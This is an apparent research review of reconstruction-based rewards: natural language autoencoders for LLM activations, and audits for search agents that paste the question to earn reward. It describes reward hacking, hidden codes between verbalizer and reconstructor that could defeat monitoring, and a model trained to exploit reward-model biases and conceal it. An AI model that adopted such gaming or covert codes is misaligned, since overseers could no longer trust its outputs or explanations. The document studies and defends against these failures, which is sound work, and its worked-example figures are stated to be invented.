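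The first network could cheat most easily by listing the names and explaining nothing. The second network could learn to rebuild the certificate from such a list, and the result would pass the comparison of facts. Rodriguez and colleagues prevent this by also training the first network to imitate reference explanations, which they produced from templates. They report that without these explanations the networks produced unintelligible text and the cycle stopped working, so the method still relies on gold supervision.

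On 420 test certificates, the system reached 90.0% soundness, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 pairings of large language models. It generates explanations in several ways and uses the comparison of facts to choose among them. The best single way reached only 61.7%, below the best language-model pairing. Selecting explanations with the same test that later grades them makes sense if the test is reliable, but it makes the 90.0% weaker evidence of how clear or accurate the explanations are to a human reader. The comparison is exact, but the network that rebuilds the certificate can make mistakes, which Rodriguez and colleagues estimate cause 3.6% of faithful explanations to fail.

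### When input and output share a language

A check on the output's form can detect copying when the input looks different from a correct output. Compilers, chemistry software and language identifiers can often tell the two apart quickly, without judging meaning. They are less useful when the output can include free text, such as a program's description or a theorem's name.

In Lean, a trainer can close most of that gap with very little effort. Software could delete the comments and rename every theorem, variable and assumption before the reconstructor reads the statement, without changing the mathematics. Some reconstructions would become less exact, because an equation such as a² + b² = c² doesn't show that the original problem was about a triangle. But that wording isn't part of what has to be proved.

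Copied words are harder to filter out of search queries. A pasted question would pass a format check, and a query contains nothing like a theorem's name that a trainer could remove without losing evidence of what the agent was looking for.

Retrosynthesis has the same difficulty. Kong and colleagues' solution relies on the input being one chemical and the answer usually containing several. A similar rule for search might require at least two different queries, but an agent could satisfy it by pasting in the question and adding a pointless second query, just as a chemical model could copy the input and add water.

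Some search agents could still benefit from a format check. An agent that searches a database may have to write its queries in SQL, a formal query language, so a pasted English question wouldn't run. The agent could hide the question in a comment or a column label, but a trainer could remove comments and replace labels before reconstruction, as in Lean.

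## When text must reconstruct a model's internal state

In the tasks so far, the input is text or a notation that a model can copy as text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, applies a reconstruction reward to a language model's internal state, which isn't text. A second model describes the state in English and a third rebuilds it from that description, as in the systems that Lek and colleagues study.

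The internal state is a list of numbers, so the describing model can't copy it into a sentence. But the state comes from a text that the other model was reading, and repeating parts of that text makes the state easier to rebuild.

### From an activation to English and back

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation for every token it has read. Later layers use these activations to predict the next token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in several of the experiments below, each activation contains 3,584 numbers.

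A natural language autoencoder uses three copies of the same model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token's usual vector. The reconstructor reads only the description. It has the original model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned formula that turns its state at that layer into a predicted activation.

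Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained. If h is the true activation, ĥ the prediction and h̄ the average activation,

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always predicts the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, its score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

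In each batch, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from them. The verbalizer's reward is the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error, so halving the error always adds the same amount to the reward. For the open models, the verbalizer was trained with GRPO. Training for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

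### Starting from Claude's guesses

Training was unstable when the verbalizer began as a plain copy of the target model. The copy had never been trained on an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a supervised warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to write Claude's answer from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from that answer.

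Claude saw only the passage, so its answers are guesses about the activation. The prompt also told Claude to end by describing the passage's final token, and the trained verbalizers continued to do so.

The warm start typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty on KL divergence from the warm-started version helps keep the descriptions fluent, and they must also stay under 500 tokens.

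### Two ways to cheat

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name two ways to earn the reward without explaining anything. The verbalizer could develop a hidden code with the reconstructor, or it could reproduce the text the target model was reading, which they call input inversion.

The first danger is serious because the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, as CycleGAN's second network did. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the fraction of variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't seen this since adding the warm start, but they expect it would return with enough further training.

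Input inversion would work because the text determines the activation. Once we know the target model and the text X it has read, no uncertainty about the activation remains:

H(h | X) = 0

The reconstructor starts with the same layers that computed the activation. If it received the whole text, it could nearly recompute the activation. The reward would be near its maximum, but an auditor who already had the text would learn nothing new.

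A search agent can copy the question from its prompt, but the verbalizer receives only the activation, so it has to decode the text before it can repeat it. It also can't copy a whole training passage, because the passages are longer than 500 tokens and exceed its length limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the trained verbalizers sometimes quote sentences from the text word for word, although most of what they write isn't quotation.

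### Testing for hidden codes

If a description carries a code in its exact wording, rewording it should damage the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

Two other changes did much more damage. One removed contradictions from the descriptions, and the other shortened the descriptions to two or three sentences. The damage may even have grown late in training. Both changes delete information as well as rewording it, so the greater damage neither proves nor rules out a code.

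An outside test on Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a model that took no part in the training to rewrite the descriptions, then measured how far the predicted activation moved, as a share of the distance to the prediction from a different conversation's description. The median rewrite moved it by 2.1%, but 5% of the rewrites moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in their text showed which ones would.

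Shuffling the words of a description moved the prediction by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that the two models share conventions about word order, but shuffled English also loses much of its ordinary meaning.

Paraphrasing can't detect a code carried by the meaning of a statement. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a story mentions a mirror whenever the story is set in a market, whether or not it mentions one. A paraphraser might change "mirror" to "looking glass", and a French translator would write "miroir". The reconstructor could still infer the market from either version, even when the story has no mirror.

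In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small models trained on fill-in-the-blank stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content is known exactly. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto exposed them by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen the original pair's descriptions. With the original reconstructor, between 53% and 89% of the statements in the coded slots affected the prediction. With the new one, only 8% to 23% did, while true statements kept their effect. One code used a detail that the target model hadn't read yet, so the statement couldn't have reported anything in the activation.

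The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the target model to keep chosen facts easy to decode, but this changes the model that the auditor wants to study. The toy models also had no large stock of ordinary English to keep them from developing codes, so codes may be rarer in full-sized systems. According to Denamganaï, Anurin found that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written for another model, with a loss equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the information is therefore in a form that other models can read. The rest could be a private convention or reflect real differences between the models.

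### False claims that cost almost nothing

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a rhyming couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, the verbalizer quoted a line about a white jacket, but the text had no such line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about the theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

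Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The reward therefore slightly favours true claims, but the results varied so much between individual claims that they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on whether a claim is true.

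Denamganaï's measurements show why the preference is weak. In one conversation, the description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" altered one claim and left the other eight as they were. On average, changing one token turned the predicted activation by about 1.6 degrees, but the prediction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. The turn was almost at right angles to the existing error, so the new error follows roughly from

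cos(new error) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives about 22.06 degrees. The average increase that Denamganaï measured for a single false claim was also 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim, increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average. The verbalizer would therefore lose more reward by rewording a true claim than by replacing it with a false one in otherwise identical text.

Denamganaï then used the reconstructor to rank descriptions. The original description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions with one changed claim in only 60.2% of comparisons (95% interval 47% to 73%). This test assumes that the original description is true. If the original claim was often false too, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and we would expect a result near 50%.

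On another released system for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the method isn't very sensitive. Even so, reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relies on the general topic. Simple decoders applied directly to the activations also recovered specific facts much less often than the topic. The verbalizer may be inventing details because the activation doesn't contain the real ones.

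Dingeto tried to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The new reward went up, but only because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences. A separate check showed no increase in the share of individual claims that mattered to the reconstruction.

### Results in auditing

Despite the false details, the descriptions have helped people find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

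In a more controlled test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the model scoring its answers, and to hide this. The agent had to find the motive behind odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

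The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the biases instead of reading them from the activation. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions report what is in the activations.

An editing experiment gives more direct evidence of a connection. In a toy setup, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. At least in this case, the description had captured something that affected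 the model's behaviour.

### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start shapes what the verbalizer's descriptions initially contain. Zhang and Turner tested the effect of false warm-start descriptions during the summer 2026 round of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Their experiment, summarised by Denamganaï, used Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on Claude's ordinary guesses and another on guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, a Claude model judged how many of each verbalizer's claims were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

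| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstruct activations almost equally well, although more than 99% of the second one's claims are implausible. Reinforcement learning improved the false descriptions slightly and made the ordinary ones much worse. This differs from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that the rate of false claims stays flat. The smaller model, a tighter 150-token limit or a different judge could explain the difference.

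Training did remove text that carried no information. In another run, every starting description ended with the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. That sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because it used tokens without helping the reconstructor.

A false claim can survive training because it varies with the passage, which can make it useful for reconstruction. For a passage about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. This is wrong, but a reader can still infer from it that the passage is about a traditional craft. If similar passages lead to similar mistakes, the reconstructor can learn to use them.

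Zhang and Turner worked with one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the configuration they adapted. Larger models seem to do better. In their comparison, 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes were plausible, as were 24% of its claims about details. But it explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either Qwen version. Choosing between these systems by reconstruction score would mean picking one of the least truthful, although the scores come from different models' activations and so aren't strictly comparable.

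### Quoting the final token

Zhang and Turner suspect that a few true details, especially the last token of the passage, account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when Claude was told to make every statement false, it almost always quoted that token correctly. For example, the textile passage broke off at "wheat", and Claude's description included that word along with an invented list of grains.

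*Some observations about NLA explanations* describes an earlier test that supports this idea. The test used Gemma 3 12B, whose descriptions usually have three paragraphs. The first gives the kind of document, the second quotes and explains some of the context, and the third describes the final token. Removing the third paragraph increased the reconstruction error much more than removing the other two together. Activations at complete words were also easier to reconstruct than those at spaces and punctuation marks, as we would expect if the token itself supplies much of the information. A word such as "rhythmic" gives much more information about the subject than a space, which can appear almost anywhere.

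Zhang and Turner also trained a version whose starting descriptions contained only the final paragraph. It explained 0.67 of the variance, close to the control's 0.70, after fewer training steps.

This is a milder form of leakage through copied words than pasting a question into a search box. The verbalizer has to find the token in the activation, so a correct quotation shows that it can read something there. But the auditor can already see the token in the original text, and a description can earn most of its reward from that one word even if the rest is wrong.

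A quick follow-up run, which the experimenters hadn't examined closely, shows how much a more exact copy would increase the reward. They used the last 64 tokens of each passage as its starting description. A reconstructor that received the exact tokens explained 0.81 of the variance, more than any of the Qwen versions that used descriptions. But the verbalizer couldn't recover the tokens from the activation, and the full round trip explained only 0.19. After reinforcement learning, the round trip explained 0.67, with text that resembled the passages in topic or tone but got most of the details wrong. Input inversion is therefore limited by the verbalizer's ability to recover text as well as by the length limit, and a verbalizer that was better at recovering text might copy more.

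A trainer could remove the reward for quoting the final token by showing that token to the reconstructor in advance, so the description would have to supply something else. If the reconstructor saw the whole text, however, an ideal one would give every description the same reward, as Shen and colleagues proved for a scorer that can read the passage. The trainer would therefore have to reveal enough of the text to discourage quotation while leaving something for the description to explain.

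### Does the description come from the text or the state?

Even an accurate description of a model's internal state may contain only what a reader could have inferred from the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this problem "text inversion" in activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Many of the oracles' apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation.

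Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) presents a similar, independently developed autoencoder. Its descriptions were often plausible but usually guesses about the surrounding text. As Denamganaï notes, the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev didn't regard this as evidence that they were good. A summary of the text is enough to tell most passages apart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of the tests they used to track their verbalizers' progress.

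Separating the two explanations requires keeping the text the same while the internal state changes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave an identical prompt to three models, all built from the same original and trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The original model's verbalizer, used without retraining, produced a different answer for each model. A paraphrase of the prompt would have been the same all three times, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations.

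Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activation from that of the model with the secret word and had the verbalizer describe the difference. Since both models read the same text, the subtraction should remove much of what the text alone contributes. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most models, and reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results on models left out of training. To use this method, an auditor needs the original model, and anything both models represent the same way cancels out.

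## Testing whether a high score means the task was done

Masking and other restrictions can stop an agent from earning the reward by copying. Even then, a search that makes the question easy to recover can end in a wrong answer.

### Failures without copying

An agent can find evidence that identifies the question but doesn't answer it. Suppose it traces the Burj Khalifa's architect to Chicago, then finds a page about how the city's population has shrunk since 1950, without the current figure the user asked for. A reader could still recover the question exactly. A reader who strictly applied An and colleagues' "N/A" rule would reject this search, but a lenient one might accept it because the missing figure isn't part of the question.

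Finding the evidence is often the hard part. *EchoSpec* tested agents on search results containing "echoes", pages that repeat a claim without being the primary evidence on it. The share of attempts that reached the primary evidence fell from 53–72% with one echo to 20–31% with eight. With eight echoes, agents that had retrieved the primary evidence went along with the repeated claim 25–34% of the time, compared with 70–85% for agents that hadn't. Better searching would therefore help a lot, but eight pages with the same wrong population for Chicago identify the question as well as a census report does, so the reconstruction reward gives the agent no reason to keep looking.

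The agent can also find the right figure and misreport it. If it reads that Chicago has 2.7 million people and tells the user 7.2 million, its reward doesn't change, because Gemini never reads the final response. This may not matter much if the model already reads well. An and colleagues' agents answered far more questions correctly than untrained ones, although nothing in the reward favoured correct responses. Still, a trainer who relies on the model's existing reading ability should check that the responses don't get worse during training.

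Gemini's memory can also inflate scores. If Gemini saw the question about George Adomian and Edward Keonjian in training, a search about Adomian alone might be enough for it to supply Keonjian's name. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a test of this kind of recall. Given 60% of each problem in a public mathematics test, one Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. Gemini's prompt forbids such recall, and GRPO cancels any help that raises all five scores equally. But if memory still raises an incomplete search's score to that of a complete one, GRPO can no longer favor the complete search. Auditing with questions written after the reconstructor's training data ended would largely avoid the problem.

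A useful detour may lower the score. For example, a careful agent might check whether a page is about the English guitarist Adrian Smith or someone else with that name. Gemini has to produce a question that justifies every step, so it might add the guitarist to its guess or reply "N/A". Lu and colleagues count verification and the elimination of wrong candidates among the useful steps in a search. They also note that a reward for the final answer gives no credit for such steps when the answer is wrong, so gold supervision has a similar weakness. With only four actions per question, discouraging detours may be a reasonable tradeoff for focused searches. For longer searches, a trainer could remove the instruction to justify every step.

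### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

Training can weaken the link between score and accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that a high score often indicates good work early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs whose quality the score measures poorly. The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where researchers have trained models on the majority vote among the models' own answers.

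*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares a 1.7B Qwen model trained on majority-vote rewards with one trained on correct answers. Early on, the majority-vote model did as well or better on three competition tests. With more training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers tested five rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence and tuned the main training settings, but nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short responses, and rewarding low entropy produced repetition.

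Under majority voting, reward rises because training makes the majority answer more common, whether it is right or wrong. If the majority answer stays the same, the ideal update multiplies its odds by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For example, if 60% of attempts give that answer and β is 1, its odds rise from 1.5 to about 4.1, so about 80% of attempts then give it. Real updates raise the odds by less. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's most likely answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three.

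*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3B model that, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions. On one problem, its reasoning correctly reached 68.4 grams of sucrose, but all the attempts ended in 0, so all of them earned the full reward.

A reconstruction reward should prevent this collapse, because nobody can recover a question from searches that are the same for every question. He et al. class rewards for recovering the original input as external, since the target comes from the data and not from the model itself, and they expect external rewards to work for longer. But searches copied from the question differ for each question, so copying gets around this protection.

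Freezing the scoring model may not help either. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that learned to exploit a frozen measure of its own confidence after about 100 steps, while a measure that changed with the model kept working for the 150 steps tested. Results can also depend on luck. In another study they review, 5 of 10 similar training runs rewarded by a judge model collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

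None of these experiments used a reconstruction reward for search. An and colleagues trained for 300 steps and plotted the reward and the number of searches during training, but not accuracy. So we can't tell whether accuracy was still rising at the end, or what would have happened over 1,000 steps.

A small trial may also miss copying. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies why majority-vote training collapses only when it uses many problems. The problems share the model's parameters, so a small push towards one answer can spread from problem to problem and grow. In a small model, removing the shared part of the updates prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Copying might spread similarly, since pasting is the same behaviour for every question, but Ding didn't test this.

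A label-free reward can be useful even when the answer it is based on is often wrong. In *TTRL* (2025), the majority answer on a set of competition problems was initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were scattered, so even when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers didn't match it and correctly earned no reward. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is not yet settled when such training works.

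Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a reward is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. In one experiment they review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7B Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Pasting the question into a search box is at least as easy to learn as writing "python", so a leak through copied words is the more dangerous kind of error.

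### An audit for a reconstruction reward

Someone about to train an agent can look for this leak with a few hundred questions. They can score a policy that pastes the question into the search box, runs one search and stops, then compare its scores with those of ordinary attempts by the untrained agent. The test also requires checking the search results, because a high score for pasting suggests a leak only when the results lack the needed evidence.

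Cosine scores for unrelated questions are usually well above zero, so the auditor should also score guesses taken from other questions and the reply "N/A". Without this baseline, a score of 0.45 might look like half credit when it is close to what an unrelated guess would get.

The next test is to keep the agent's queries but replace the search results with those from another question. The score should fall most of the way to the baseline. It helps to try both unrelated and closely related replacements. Gemini can easily reject results about cooking, whereas results about the architect of the Shanghai Tower test whether it notices a smaller mismatch.

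The second test restores the original results and removes the queries. Some drop in the score is normal, because the queries show which fact on a page mattered. The two tests are most useful together.

| Score with swapped results | Score without queries | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The reconstructor needs both, as the masked design intends |
| Falls | Stays high | The results identify the question by themselves |
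| Stays high | Falls | The queries give the question away |
| Stays high | Stays high | The queries and the results each give the question away, perhaps because a page reprints it |

The prompt can affect both tests. Gemini may reply "N/A" only because the altered trajectory looks odd, which would make the reward seem more sensitive to evidence than it is. Repeating the tests without the "N/A" rule would show how much of the drop comes from that rule.

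*Search-G1* (2026) builds similar tests into training. It estimates whether the agent could have answered without searching and how much deleting the evidence would matter. The agent gets credit for relying on evidence only when it couldn't have answered from memory.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

The next step needs questions with known answers. The auditor samples several attempts at each question, grades the answers and checks whether correct attempts score higher than wrong ones. The auditor must compare only attempts at the same question, as GRPO does.

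A standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows that the usual version, which pools responses across questions, can be misleading. For example, one question might have nine correct responses out of ten, with all ten scored 1, while another has one correct response out of ten, with all ten scored 0. The AUROC over all 20 responses is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5 because every response has the same score.

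The same paper recommends calculating the AUROC for each question and averaging the results. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar measure, the share of right-and-wrong pairs from the same question in which the right response has the higher confidence. Either measure would work here. Both exclude questions that the agent always gets right or always gets wrong, so the auditor needs enough questions with mixed results. With five attempts at each of 80 such questions, chance typically moves the average by 0.03 or 0.04 from 0.5, so a result of 0.53 would mean little, while 0.65 would be good evidence that the score is useful.

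Variation in the scores doesn't show that a high score means the task was done. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures the share of questions on which the reward differs between attempts, since GRPO gets no training signal from the rest. This measure works well when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. But a cosine reward would score almost 100% on it even if all the variation came from Gemini's choice of words.

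### What to track during training

During training, one chart should show word overlap with the question, the number of searches, the average score and accuracy on held-out questions. Overlap should be measured using the query that shares the most words with the question. Multi-hop questions should be kept separate from those that one search can answer, because an average over both can hide a problem.

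| What happens during training | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Score and overlap rise, searches fall, and multi-hop accuracy stalls or falls | Copying | Hide more of the queries or show only the results |
| Score rises and accuracy stalls, but overlap stays low | Reworded copying, a hidden code or a quirk of the reconstructor | Paraphrase the queries and rescore with another reconstructor |
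| Score and searches rise, but accuracy stalls | Extra searches that make the question easier to guess without helping to answer it | Lower the limit on searches or score only the results that support the answer |
| Score rises and the results contain the answer more often, but accuracy falls | Worse final responses | Add a separate check on the response |

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and measuring the reward's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also suggest reporting results for individual problems. In one study they review, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

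A sudden jump in the score can also be a warning sign. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward from majority voting and the KL penalty both rose sharply at about the time held-out accuracy collapsed. The trainer should save earlier versions of the agent and decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy will stop the run.

If changing the mask doesn't help, adding a few gold answers might. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which correct answers for a carefully chosen 20% of the problems prevented a collapse, but correct answers for a random 20% didn't.

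### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A trainer has 200 questions with known answers, half of which need one search and half several. The untrained agent attempts each question five times, and the reconstructor receives masked queries and the full results.

| What the reconstructor reads | Average score, one-search questions | Average score, multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
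| Ordinary attempts | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Question pasted once | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary queries, swapped results | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary results, no queries | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Nothing; the guess comes from another question | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On the one-search questions, the reward looks reasonable. Pasting scores well, but the trainer finds that the pasted queries usually retrieve the answer. Swapping the search results removes 0.39 of the 0.54 points above the baseline, so the score depends mostly on what the agent found.

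Multi-hop questions are a problem because pasting scores slightly higher on them than real searching, although the trainer finds that one search rarely brings back all the evidence. Swapping the results removes only 0.08 of the 0.36 points above the baseline. The ordinary words that the mask leaves visible probably reveal these questions.

The trainer then compares scores with correctness. Of the four groups shown here, A and B need one search, and C and D need several.

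| Question | Scores of correct attempts | Scores of wrong attempts | AUROC within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.64, 0.66 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.69, 0.71, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.50 |

If we pool the 20 attempts, there are 100 ways to pair a correct one with a wrong one, and the correct one scores higher in 80 of them. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.80, but the average AUROC within questions is 0.50, no better than chance. The score is high on A and B because simple questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, but it doesn't distinguish correct from wrong attempts at the same question.

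GRPO would therefore reinforce wrong answers about as readily as right ones. In group A, the mean is 0.908 and the standard deviation is about 0.017, so the wrong attempt gets an advantage of about +0.70. Four groups are too few to prove anything, but if 80 mixed groups give the same two figures, the trainer shouldn't start a long run with this reward.

Here is what might happen if the trainer went ahead anyway.

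| Training step | Highest overlap of any query | Searches per attempt | Average score | One-search accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Training appears to succeed for the first 100 steps. By step 200, the agent is pasting more and searching less, and its multi-hop accuracy has started to fall. Accuracy on questions that need only one search hardly changes, so a trainer who tested only on those would miss the decline. Stopping at step 100 would preserve the best agent, but the reward would still be flawed.

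To keep the agent from scoring well by pasting the question into a query, the trainer hides any query that contains more than 80% of the question's words but still shows its results. An agent that pastes the question first and then searches properly still gets credit for the later searches. On multi-hop questions, the pasting policy now scores 0.44 instead of 0.68, while ordinary attempts drop only from 0.66 to 0.63. Swapping the results now lowers the ordinary score to 0.40, and the average AUROC within questions rises to 0.66. These results justify a short training run, but the agent could still learn to copy 79% of the words or to reword the question. The trainer therefore needs to keep monitoring multi-hop accuracy and repeat the swap test on the trained agent's own searches.

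### Checking the evidence directly

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores how an agent uses its evidence instead of inferring this from the question. It proposes a training method called VERITAS and three measures of faithfulness: whether each search follows from the agent's reasoning, whether the reasoning uses the search results, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning.

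Agents trained on gold answers did well on answer accuracy but less well on using their search results. For Search-R1 on HotpotQA, a judge model rated only 56% of the reasoning after a search as making proper use of the results. Adding a reward for correct formatting raised Search-R1's average accuracy on seven datasets from 43.1% to 43.6%, but lowered its score for using the results from 0.608 to 0.363. The version with this reward often moved on to the next query without discussing what it had found.

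VERITAS adds small rewards for faithfulness to the usual reward for a correct answer. One of these rewards comes from a 14B model that judges whether the reasoning uses the results. Xu and colleagues trained this judge on 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it agreed with a human on 91 of 100 test cases. With only this reward added, the score for using the results rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and average accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%.

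Training with the faithfulness reward can raise an agent's score for using the results while lowering its accuracy. Xu and colleagues got these results by rewarding only correct answers during the first pass through the data and then introducing the new reward gradually. When they used it from the start, the score for using the results was even higher, at 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%. Performance also fell when they gave the faithfulness rewards more than about a twentieth of the weight of the correct-answer reward.

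Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, look at the sources behind an answer. Their reward model, CSEG-RM, reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations. It then works through up to six checks:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two sources support it?
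3. Do those sources have independent origins?
4. Do the sources agree, and if not, did the answer acknowledge the conflict?
5. Does the answer combine agreeing sources without overstating them, or say which source holds which view?
6. If the sources conflict, does the answer weigh their authority, age and consistency sensibly?

The label is the number of the first failed check, or 7 if the answer passes every applicable check. The reward is (label − 1) / 6, so an answer that fails the third check earns 2/6, or about 0.33.

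Zhao and colleagues applied the checks to 256 searches by a commercial assistant, Tencent Yuanbao, whose answers had all passed a correctness test. Of these, 112 failed one of the first three checks. In 85 cases, the answer cited several pages whose information all came from the same source. Such pages resemble the echoes that can mislead a search agent, and a reconstruction reward would not detect them. The data come mainly from one Chinese service, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

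CSEG-RM needs labelled examples of good and bad use of evidence, though not a gold answer for each question. Natural searches rarely reached the later checks, so Zhao and colleagues rewrote answers and added documents to produce 4,607 examples that either fail at chosen points or pass. Training on these raised a 4B model's labelling accuracy from 38.3% to 83.9% on a separate set that frontier models and human experts had helped check.

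Zhao and colleagues then used CSEG-RM to train an 8B model to write better answers from fixed search results. The average label from a different judge model rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on 512 questions, and the share of answers with a label of at least 5 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. They don't claim that the answers became more accurate. An answer can cite its sources carefully and still be false if every retrieved source repeats the same error.

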